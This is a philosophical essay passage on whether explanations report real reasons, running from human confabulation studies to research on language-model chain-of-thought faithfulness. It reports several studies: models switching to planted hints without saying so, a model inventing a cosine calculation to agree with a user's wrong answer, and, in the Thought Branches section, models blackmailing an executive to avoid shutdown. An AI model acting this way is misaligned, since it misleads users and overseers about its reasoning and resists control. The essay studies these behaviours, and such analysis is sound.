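Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. He objects that Nisbett and Wilson treat anything that influenced a choice as a reason for it. People hardly ever choose stockings *for* their position on a table, but the position might make one pair seem smoother, and a shopper might then choose that pair for its smoothness. If she says she chose them "because they're smoother", she reports her reason correctly even though the stockings are no smoother than the others. Sandis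 says that reasons "nest" within facts like the position, which explain why something struck a person as a reason but are not reasons themselves.

He illustrates this with Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit although his moods affect his grades. In one mood, a reference to Julio Iglesias strikes Moody as pedestrian, though in another he might have found it imaginative. If he gives the essay a low grade, his reason is that the reference was pedestrian, and his mood explains why it seemed that way to him. He can report that reason correctly and still be badly wrong about his grading, because he also believes that he applies stable criteria. A student would need to know about his mood to judge whether the grade was fair.

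The reply works for Moody, who read a real reference and judged it before settling on a grade. The stockings case is harder, because the superior smoothness was imaginary. Sandis denies that this matters, because people can act on false considerations. He discusses market research in which people said they didn't buy kippers because they disliked the taste, though 40 per cent of those who said so had never tasted one. In another study, housewives spent several weeks trying what they thought were three different detergents, though only the boxes differed. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they praised the third. In his view, the women misjudged the detergents but did not misreport their reasons for preferring one.

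Sandis is right that an imagined quality can be a genuine reason. If a walker mistakes a bush for a bear and runs away, she runs because of the bear, and it would be odd to tell her she had misreported her reason. But she already believed she saw a bear when she started running. Sandis's reply likewise works only if the shopper thought the stockings were smoother before she chose them, and this thought helped produce her choice.

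One shopper might feel each pair of stockings in turn, find the last one slightly finer and pick it. Another might pick the last pair without noticing any difference and, when asked why, look down and decide that it must be the fineness. Both would give the same answer, but only the second would have invented a reason. Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons after the shoppers had announced their choices, so we can't tell from their results how many shoppers were of each kind. Sandis says the evidence confirms that position and packaging affect choices by altering people's beliefs about their reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson did not measure what anyone believed before choosing.

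Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, takes the opposite view of the shoppers, arguing that they generally would not have formed their preferences on the basis of a perceived reason, because the stockings were all the same. That reason is not enough, since identical things can seem different, as the detergents did. Sandis's reply is more convincing for the detergent users than for people who glanced at some stockings, because the detergent users had weeks to form an impression and some thought that the product had ruined their clothes.

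Sandis suggests a test for such cases. A stated reason is idle if the packaging, say, would have led to the purchase whatever the buyer took her reason to be. An experimenter could apply the test by telling some shoppers in advance that the four pairs are identical. If those shoppers still chose the right-most pair most often, beliefs about quality were probably not producing the preference. Sandis also accepts that some stated reasons are idle. In Jonathan Haidt's interviews about harmless taboo violations, people offered one reason after another, gave each up when the interviewer showed it was irrelevant, and rarely changed their minds. Sandis concludes that they held their moral beliefs for no reason at all.

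### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Choice blindness experiments avoid much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter knows that the participant is explaining a choice they didn't make. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and chooses the more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter uses a card trick to swap the photographs, hands the participant the face they rejected, and asks why they chose it. In the original study, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps.

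In a later version, 80 participants each judged 15 pairs, with four seconds for each pair, and detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained their supposed choice at length. One participant praised the big eyes and shapely mouth of a face they had rejected seconds earlier.

The original choice may have been well based. Suppose someone picks a face for its smile and then, after the swap, says that she liked the other woman's hair. She still chose because of the smile, but she gives a different reason. She isn't lying, because she has false information about which face she picked. This is closer to a misreport of a sound basis than the stockings case is. Sandis replies that participants may have had no reason for the original choice, in which case they invented one. That may be true of some quick preferences between faces, but those participants would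 still have made a misreport, though of a different kind.

Keeling describes a version by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) in which it is harder to do without reasons. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements, and the experimenters then secretly reversed some of the statements. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two altered positions as their own. Two people had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent, but then explained why such an action is never permissible. One said that innocents should never be hurt and that people should always find another way. Neither mentioned upbringing or any other cause that wasn't a reason. Keeling thinks this is typical, and argues that people confabulate because they want to have met a rational obligation to know the reasons for their own attitudes.

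Johansson and colleagues also compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones. They had expected people to sound less emotional, less specific and less certain about a face they hadn't chosen. Independent raters in the original study found no such differences, and a later computer analysis of 391 reports found very few differences of any kind. These results show that fluency and detail are poor signs of accuracy. They don't show that people also invent their reasons for real choices, since true and false accounts can sound alike. If somebody edited the refund assistant's log to show a refusal and then asked the assistant for its reason, the fluency of its answer would likewise be poor evidence that the answer was accurate.

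### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation with the steps that produced its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network from "features", patterns of activity that people can often label with a concept. They then traced which features contributed to a given output.

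Researchers found that the model computed 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. In one, which estimated the size of the answer, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which worked out the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. This step resembles looking up an entry in a memorised addition table. The network then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

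Lindsey and colleagues next asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered correctly. When they asked how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. But they traced the answer in this conversation to the same features as before.

This is close to a pure misreport, because the answer seems to rest on the numbers in the right way. Another experiment supports this. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also helps the model give the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting 36 years from 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model changed the year to 1998, which ends in 8 because 9 and 9 make 18. If the digits had mattered only by making the prompt longer, swapping the feature would not have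 changed the year in that way.

The explanation describes a different way of getting the answer. It omits the rough estimate and includes a carried 1 that the model didn't use. It is partly right, because the model did use the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5.

Sandis's distinction doesn't seem to make the explanation correct. The traced features are steps in an addition, and the explanation also describes steps in an addition, so "I estimated about 92" and "I carried the 1" are conflicting accounts of the same stage of the sum. The distinction might help if the features, like Moody's moods, lay behind the model's reasons without being part of its reasoning.

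A better defence is that the model took the question as a request for steps a reader could check, much as a teacher who knows a sum by heart might write out the carrying for a pupil. Even so, the model's explanation was in the first person and the past tense, and most readers would take it as a report of what the model had done.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped the circuits that do the adding. If so, the misreport came from something like ignorance. The model gave a plausible account of how people add, much as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* gave a plausible account of how stories affect people. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it represented its real method and concealed it. There was also nothing wrong with the answer itself, unlike in the paper's cosine problem,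 where the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

The evidence about the real method is good but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their technique gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does, so they could have missed a carrying step. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls their results suggestive rather than definitive. He studied a different model, Olmo-3, and found that probes could read information about carries from its activations. But when he replaced activations with those from a matching sum that had the opposite carry, the model never produced the full answer that the change should have led to in 64 attempts. He therefore could not show that the model used the information as a carry.

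Research on other models points to several ways of adding. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B solves several smaller problems in parallel, finding the remainder of the sum after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks, reports a search for a separate "carry the one" variable in a Llama model. The search appeared to succeed, but it failed completely once the test examples no longer tied the carry to the tens digit of the answer.

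*Modular Arithmetic* (2025), however, presents evidence that models work out each digit of a sum in a largely independent circuit and probably handle carries elsewhere, which is closer to the schoolbook method. The sentence about carrying the 1 could therefore be a misreport from Claude 3.5 Haiku but roughly accurate from another model, so we can't judge it without knowing how the particular model adds.

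It also matters that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer first, because the carrying of the 1 that it wrote out afterward could not have been part of how it added. Dalton found that, at least in the fully trained version of Olmo-3, blocking attention to lines about carries in the model's chain of thought changed its predictions for later text more than blocking comparable random lines did. Writing out a carry before answering can therefore be part of how a model adds.

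### Misexplaining oneself and misexplaining the world

An explanation can contain a falsehood and still correctly report why a decision was made. Suppose the customer lied about her lamp being cracked, but the assistant believed her and granted the refund for that reason. "Because your lamp arrived damaged" is then wrong about the lamp but right about the basis of the refund. The loyalty message has the opposite fault, since she had been a customer for nine years but did not get the refund for that reason.

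The two faults are easy to confuse when measuring how often models explain things correctly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 two kinds of technical problem and checked the results on GPT-5.2. In each round, the model read measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, and chose a change. He then recorded whether the change had helped and whether the measurements had moved as the hypothesis implied.

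One task was to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, treated them. The model's changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations held up only 41 per cent of the time. For example, it proposed speeding up a program called jacobi-2d through vectorisation, which processes several numbers at once. This was meant to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor can't find data in its fastest memory. The program ran slightly faster, by a factor of 1.0127 at best, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.17 to 22.18 per cent.

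The other task was to tune the training settings of a small image-recognition network. The model's explanations were correct 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent of the time. In one round, it correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made learning unstable. It then capped the size of the updates, but the network's validation loss, a measure of its error, rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

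Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on how much the model can observe. Training a network yields direct measurements of error and stability, whereas hardware counters give only indirect clues about what a processor is doing. However, the tasks differ in other ways too, and he didn't vary observability on its own. He also puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 percentage points. In his appendix, he varied how much history the model could see and found much lower success rates for its changes, 33.3 per cent with five past rounds and 20 per cent with ten. The headline figures are therefore best read as results from particular set-ups.

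Even if the figures are exact, the 41 per cent measures how often the model was right about programs, not how often it described its own decisions accurately. With jacobi-2d, the model may have chosen vectorisation because it represented cache misses as the problem. In that case it reported its basis correctly and was wrong about the processor, like the women who chose a detergent for qualities it didn't have. Or it may have chosen vectorisation because programmers commonly recommend it for such loops, and added the cache misses to make its explanation more convincing. The flat miss rate is consistent with both possibilities.

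The scores don't establish Chacón Sartori's stronger conclusion, that the model's actions in both tasks are not properly based on its explanations. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a correct diagnosis has based the prescription on that diagnosis, even if the patient gets worse. Likewise, the model may have capped the updates because it had found the instability, but picked a remedy that didn't work. To find out, an experimenter would have to replace the diagnosis with a different one and see whether the model still chose the same remedy.

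## Combined failures, and influences that are not reasons

The refund assistant can fail in both ways at once. Suppose this customer attached no photograph, and the assistant is the version that approves any list of five or more lines. Its list has exactly five: the cracked base, the 12 days, her nine years as a customer, the packaging, and her wish for money back. The assistant approves the refund and tells her she is getting it because the lamp arrived damaged and she reported it in time. The decision is deviantly formed, and the explanation describes a check of damage and dates that never took place.

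We can ask of any refund whether it rests properly on its reasons, and whether the explanation of it is accurate. Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis** | The assistant approves because of the crack and the 12 days, and cites both. | The assistant approves because of the crack and the 12 days, and cites her nine years of custom. |
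| **Deviant formation** | The assistant approves because its list has five lines, and cites the length of the list. | The assistant approves because its list has five lines, and cites the crack and the 12 days. |

The customer gets exactly the same message in the top-left case, where nothing is wrong, as in the bottom-right case, where everything is.

### Can an explanation of a deviant decision be accurate?

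The bottom-left case, an accurate explanation of a deviant decision, is at least possible. It looks strange because no shop has ever received a message like "Your file came to five lines, and I approve at five," but people do say such things. The panicking climber could truthfully say afterwards, "I panicked and opened my hand", without pretending that he decided to open it to get rid of the weight.

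It is harder to assess the sentence nearly everybody would use instead, "I approved it because it was damaged." When the list has exactly five lines, deleting the one about the crack makes the assistant refuse, so the damage did help to cause the refund. If "because" only names a cause, the sentence is true, just as "the barn burned down because he dropped a match" is true although it leaves out the straw and the wind. On this view, the assistant in the bottom-right case has given an incomplete but true explanation, and the ordinary explanation of a decision can be accurate no matter how deviantly the decision was formed.

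*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) lends this view some support. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a network's computation is spread over many parts, and that summarizing it in a few sentences necessarily loses information. They think researchers too often treat an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. Their argument concerns omitted hints rather than deviance, but someone could extend it to say that the route from the crack to the refund is just one more detail lost in the summary.

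But a customer who asks "Why did you approve it?" is asking for the reason for which the assistant decided. If she hears "because it was damaged", she will think that the damage counted in her favour and that an undamaged lamp would have got her nothing. For the line-counting assistant that is wrong, because "the base is intact" fills a line just as well. The answer presents the damage as the basis of a decision that had no basis. If so, explaining any deviant decision in the ordinary vocabulary of reasons misreports it.

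The case for calling it a misreport seems stronger. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail when an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. Somebody who knows only that the assistant approved the refund "because it was damaged" can reproduce this customer's result, but will wrongly predict a refusal for a talkative customer whose lamp is fine. The match explanation doesn't mislead in this way. One can take the implication back by adding a rather peculiar second clause: "I approved it because of the line about the damage, though a line about anything would have done." That report is accurate and belongs in the bottom-left case.

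The two failures are therefore separate but not fully independent. A deviant decision makes a misreport likely, because only an unusual sort of explanation avoids one, but a misreport doesn't make a deviant decision likely, as the loyalty message showed. A language model may be especially unlikely to produce the unusual explanation, since its training text must contain many refunds explained by damage and hardly any explained by the number of lines in a file.

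A single decision can also fall in more than one cell. If the assistant checks for damage but treats the date as just another line, its explanation "because it arrived damaged and you reported it in time" is accurate only about the damage.

### Reasoning and report in the same text

The table assumes that the assistant has finished deciding before it starts explaining. With a chain of thought, this assumption often fails.

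Suppose the assistant writes, before it answers, "The shop makes an exception for anyone who has been a customer for more than five years, so a refund is due." No such exception exists. If the assistant approves the refund because of that sentence, so that changing "five" to "ten" would have produced a refusal, then it has decided for a bad reason and disclosed that reason in the log. But if the crack and the 12 days had already settled the matter, and changing the sentence would have made no difference, then the assistant has decided properly and misreported why. The text is the same in both cases, and it misstates the shop's rule in both.

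Experiments have found chains of both kinds. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes some early experiments. Gao (2023) changed a number in the middle of a chain for a word problem by up to 3 in either direction, and some GPT models still reached the correct answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) corrupted chains in other ways and found that on many tasks the models ignored the chain when giving their conclusion. In *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to make models rely on their chains by penalising unfaithful reasoning, but found that the answers were often causally independent of the chains' content, however long and strategic the chains looked. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often settle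 on the answer before the chain begins.

An idle chain can still be accurate. The LessWrong post credits the blogger nostalgebraist with observing that a chain's influence on the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to be faithful. A clerk may see at a glance that a lamp qualifies for a refund and then write out the damage and the date for the file. The writing played no part in his decision, but it correctly states why he approved the refund. So an experiment showing that a chain only accompanies the reasoning doesn't settle whether the chain describes that reasoning correctly.

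Different parts of a chain can also play different roles. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. Their chains included declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive. For each sentence in a chain, the researchers had the model rewrite the rest from that point 100 times and compared the outcomes. Declarations about survival usually disappeared for good after one to four rewritings, and removing them hardly changed the rate or kind of blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had more effect on the outcome.

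If this is right, the plan helped to form the decision and the declaration had little effect, so a reader who took the declaration for the motive would have been misled. Macar and colleagues are careful to call it a null finding. Their method only looks at text, and a concern for survival could act inside the network without being written down.

### Planted hints

Much of the best-known evidence that models' reasoning is unfaithful comes from experiments in which researchers plant an influence in the prompt. That influence needn't be one of the model's reasons, so the evidence doesn't obviously belong anywhere in the table.

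The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. Most models ignore most hints. The experimenter keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and calculates the share of these in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer favoured by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct options, and found that these influenced models whose chains of thought never mentioned them. Yanda Chen and colleagues then tested two reasoning models with six types of hint in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). Young reports that when a hint made a difference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only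 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young also reports that the chains that did not mention the hint tended to be longer.

To test more than two models, Young ran the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints always favoured a wrong answer. Five of the six types were written into the prompt, and these produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and judged whether it depended on the hint. By that measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size made little difference.

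A second method of scoring first searched the chain for telltale words such as "professor", and sent only the chains without them to a panel of three other models. It gave 82.6 per cent overall. The two methods disagree far more about some hints than others:

| What the hint claims | Admitted, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
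| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It caused only 186 switches.)

In the professor row, nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half presented the answer as resting on his opinion. A model can mention the professor, set his opinion aside, and then argue for his answer as if it had reached that answer unaided. Whether this counts as admitting the hint depends on what the researcher wants to know. Choices about what to count also make studies hard to compare. Young got 74.8 per cent from DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. He suggests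 that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his judge used a broader definition.

Young also ran a cruder word search separately on the chains and on the final answers. It found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. He may be right, but final answers are usually short and leave out nearly everything in the chain. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer is usually not told about the hint.

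A hint can change a model's answer in quite different ways. We therefore can't tell what went wrong from the percentage of cases in which the model switches to the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

A professor's opinion is evidence. If the model gives that answer because an expert believes it, the hint is one of the model's reasons, and quite possibly a sensible one, rather than an outside influence. A chain of thought that then cites only chemistry misreports the basis for the answer, because it leaves out the most important reason.

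Alternatively, the model may be more likely to answer B simply because the letter has just appeared in the prompt. The professor's opinion would then favour B and cause the model to answer B, but not *because* it favours B, so the decision would be deviantly formed. One could test this by reversing the hint, as with the climber's frightening thought, telling the model that a professor is certain the answer is *not* B and seeing whether it still moves towards B. Young's results can't settle this, because every hint in his study recommends its own target.

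The hint might also act earlier, by affecting which considerations come up while the model reasons. The chain would then omit the hint but still include the considerations on which the model based its decision.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to find out how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. They used small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and at least 80 per cent of the switches came with no mention of the hint, much as in earlier work. For the chains that kept silent, they compared the probability of the hinted answer under different pairings of question and chain. Write p(question, chain) for that probability. Then

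- direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)
- indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

One measures the direct effect by adding the hint but making the model answer from the chain it wrote without the hint, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the chain written with it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and every set of questions, although the chains never mentioned a professor. The direct effect was often about as large. When tags in the prompt revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. When the only hint was a black square beside the suggested option (and beside the correct options in some worked examples), more of the influence went through the chain. The same experimental design, scored with the same percentage,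 therefore detects both chains that merely accompany an answer and chains that help to produce it.

They have another argument that seems less persuasive. They reason that if a chain omits the hint only because it is a compressed account, sampling more chains should eventually produce one that mentions it. With the professor hint, Gemma produced at least one admission in 16 attempts nearly 90 per cent of the time, though the two Llama models stayed below 50 per cent. With the tags and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many chains that omit the professor hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But we can't conclude much about the other 15 attempts from one admission in 16, and the contrast between hints may only mean that models are more likely to mention professors than black squares. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned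 the hint was also poor at it, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. They repeated some of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held, but they don't report doing so for this test.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues observed a suggested answer shaping Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning. They gave the model a problem in which it had to find the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round the result down. The model can't work out such a cosine without a calculator. When the researchers asked for the answer without suggesting one, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. It had guessed, and the traced features showed no sign of a calculation.

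In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4, which was wrong, and asked the model to check. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4. Tracing the features behind "0.8" led back to the user's 4 and to the 5 in the upcoming multiplication. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed, then written the result as if it had computed the cosine. On an easier problem with a square root in place of the cosine, the model did carry out the steps it wrote.

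Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as the model making up a plausible argument in order to agree with the user. "In order to" implies a purpose, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The tracing shows the direction of the computation, which is enough to identify what was wrong with the chain.

The example doesn't look like deviant formation. The model used the *content* of the user's claim, and presumably would have written 0.6 for the cosine if the user had claimed to get 3. The user's getting 4 is some reason to think the answer is 4, but it's a bad one here, because the user asked for a check and you can't check an answer by assuming it. The model's decision rested on that reason, and its chain of thought misreported it by inventing a computation of the cosine.

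The chain also contributed to the answer. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4, and once the model had written "0.8", it may have carried out that step exactly as written. But the chain doesn't show where the 0.8 came from. Similarly, if a customer told a refund assistant that a colleague had already promised her the money, the assistant could fill in a delivery date that would make the promise correct.

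### Nudged reasoning

In the cosine problem, the suggested answer determined a step. Macar and colleagues argue that an unmentioned hint usually has a milder effect. A model writing a chain of thought makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and check. A hint can slightly bias each choice without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result "nudged reasoning" and describe it as a real but biased reasoning process.

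To test this, they gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 each of a set of MMLU questions 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

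The more of the chain they pasted in, the more often the unhinted model ended up at the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The unhinted model also didn't immediately correct course, as it might have if the pasted sentences had been absurd. Across all the chains they collected, the word "Wait", which these models tend to use to begin a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint.

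Macar and colleagues contrast this with the view that a model given a hint has its answer from the start and then makes up a justification. They also point out that more than 80 per cent of the hints in earlier work by Chua and Evans did not change the answer, which would be odd if models simply took their conclusions from the hints.

The pasting experiment supports them less than it seems to. The text of the chain favours the hinted answer by itself, but a justification made up after the fact would do that too, just as a competent barrister's speech gradually persuades people whatever the barrister believes. The researchers also chose the 40 questions because the hint worked on them. Some other evidence points towards justification after the fact. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes trained on models' internal activations to predict, before a model began writing its chain, that it would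 rationalise a hinted option. This isn't decisive either, because a model can have a detectable leaning before its answer is settled. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the hint, which would fit the mixture of direct and indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured.

The other experiment in *Thought Branches* used an influence that is clearly not evidence. Qwen3-8B read a CV for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. Only the name on the CV changed, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Chains of thought almost never mention race or gender in such decisions. Macar and colleagues grouped the sentences in the chains by meaning and estimated how each group affected the decision. For example, remarks that the candidate's last job had been more senior strongly pushed the decision towards a refusal.

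Some groups of sentences appeared more often for Black women and others for white men, and the difference in frequency correlated only loosely with the effect on the decision (0.25). In a separate regression, which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect across eight CVs, though the result was statistically significant for only five. Although this figure does not come from an intervention, it suggests that much of the bias worked through which true things the model mentioned about the candidate.

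Assuming that a model has been nudged in this way, has it misreported its reasons, decided deviantly, or neither?

Suppose a customer with a cracked lamp writes to the shop for the third time, 35 days after delivery, and mentions that a friend once got a refund there. The friend's refund is irrelevant to her claim, but the remark leads the assistant to check her earlier messages, and it finds that she first reported the crack on day 12. It approves the refund and tells her that the lamp arrived damaged and she reported it in time. Without the remark, it would have relied on her latest message and refused.

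Neither failure has occurred. The information about the crack and the date affected the decision because of its content, and the assistant would have refused if either had been different. The assistant cited both in its explanation. The remark about the friend explains how the assistant came to have its reasons, much as Professor Moody's mood explains why a reference struck him as pedestrian. The remark is an outside influence, and in this case it improved the decision.

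That verdict depends on what the explanation claims. If the assistant had added that it searches every customer's messages equally carefully, that would have been a false claim about its general habits, not about its basis for this refund. Similarly, a chain of thought that calls a candidate too senior can accurately state why the model rejected her, but it becomes false if it adds that her name made no difference.

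Whether the chain of thought misreports the model's reasons also depends on how strong the hint is. Suppose the hint is so strong that the model would have found something to support B whatever the question contained. The considerations in its chain would then have no effect on the answer, and a chain that presented them as the basis of the answer would be a misreport. An experimenter could test this by keeping the hint and changing the facts so that they favour A more heavily. If the answer moves to A, the facts were still having some influence. There are presumably many cases between a hint that slightly favours B and one that guarantees it, so nobody should expect a sharp line.

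A nudged decision can be unacceptable even when neither failure is found. The model may have given each rejected candidate true and relevant reasons, and really decided on those reasons, but the employer would still be treating people differently because of their names. Detecting this requires comparing many chains for the same CV, because no single chain would show it.

### Types of unfaithfulness that readers can spot

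Most people who want to know whether a chain is faithful can examine only the chain itself. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to work within this limit. They collected over 1,000 chains from four models on questions of logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. Two experts read the chains, marked more than 300 as unfaithful, and sorted these into two types.

*Post-hoc reasoning* made up 41.66 per cent of the unfaithful chains. In these, the model fixes on an answer and then constructs steps to justify it. *Spurious reasoning chains* made up 57.71 per cent. Their steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Each type has four subtypes. The most common sign of post-hoc reasoning was that the model argued at length for the chosen option and barely considered the others. Nearly half of the spurious chains skipped an essential step.

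Post-hoc reasoning, as Shen and colleagues define it, is a misreport whenever the chain of thought presents its steps as what led to the answer. The definition doesn't specify what did lead to the answer. The model may have settled on it for good reasons, for bad reasons, or because of something that isn't a reason at all, such as a black square.

Spurious chains are harder to classify, because the classification depends largely on whether the chain carried out the reasoning. If it did, a missing step may mean that the model reasoned badly, that it did that step internally, or that the earlier steps produced the answer in a way that didn't depend on their content. Only the last would be deviant formation. If the chain merely accompanied the reasoning, a missing step is at worst a misreport by omission, and the chain may just be brief.

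The experts agreed closely, but only about the texts they read. In one published example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The chain traces the word to a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for any phrase, and picks the correct option. It is labelled "unfaithful" on the ground that it overturns its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to see what it overturns. Even if it did contradict itself, people who are honestly thinking aloud do so fairly often.

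Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly from its written text, and they leave later work to check whether the signs they looked for match that reasoning. Those signs seem most likely to fail when a decision is deviantly formed. For example, a careful reader would probably mark the line-counting assistant's chain of thought as faithful.

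## Evidence about how a decision was formed

To find out that the line-counting assistant counts lines, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the decision changes. Philosophers who study belief have tried to specify what must result from such a change. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, states the conditions precisely enough to test on a machine.

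The basing relation holds between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. *Basing as Conjuring* (2015) extends the term to intentions, actions and choices. McCain writes only about belief, and doubts that an account of justified belief must also cover justified action. But his conditions are causal and can be applied to decisions.

### Changing a reason to see what rests on it

McCain starts from James Woodward's view of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. An intervention is surgical. It sets the value of X by itself, and affects Y only through X. A belief then rests on a person's reasons if it meets three conditions:

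1. Each reason is a *direct cause*. Some change to it would change the belief while everything else stays fixed.
2. Each reason is an *actual cause*. Changing it from the value it really has would change the belief, once we hold the causes on other routes at values that would not have changed the belief by themselves.
3. The reasons are enough. If we removed every other direct cause, the person would still hold the belief.

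McCain uses an arson example to distinguish actual causes from direct causes. Agent Smith plants a firebomb that fails to go off, but a short circuit in the same room throws a spark that starts a fire. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire but not a direct one, because it starts the fire only through the spark. The bomb is a direct cause because a working bomb could start a fire without any spark, but it isn't an actual cause because it didn't go off.

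McCain's conditions also cover people with more than one motive. Suppose Sally has good reasons for a belief, but also wants it to be true so badly that she would believe it without them. If we took away only her reasons, she would still believe it, and we would wrongly conclude that her reasons play no part in her belief. McCain's second condition lets us set her wish aside first, and then she stops believing when we take away her reasons.

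Deviant cases fail the first condition. Plantinga saw something that made him spill his tea and scald his leg, so the sight led to his belief that his leg hurt. But if we hold the scald fixed, what he saw makes no difference to that belief. In another of McCain's cases, Sally's good reasons for a belief make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought makes her form the belief. If we hold that thought fixed, her reasons have no effect on whether she forms the belief.

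In *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, Flowerree objects that evidence can never be a direct cause of belief. Evidence affects belief by making something seem true to us. If we hold fixed that it seems true, and that we are disposed to believe what seems true, changing the evidence does not change the belief. McCain's conditions would then imply that no belief is based on evidence.

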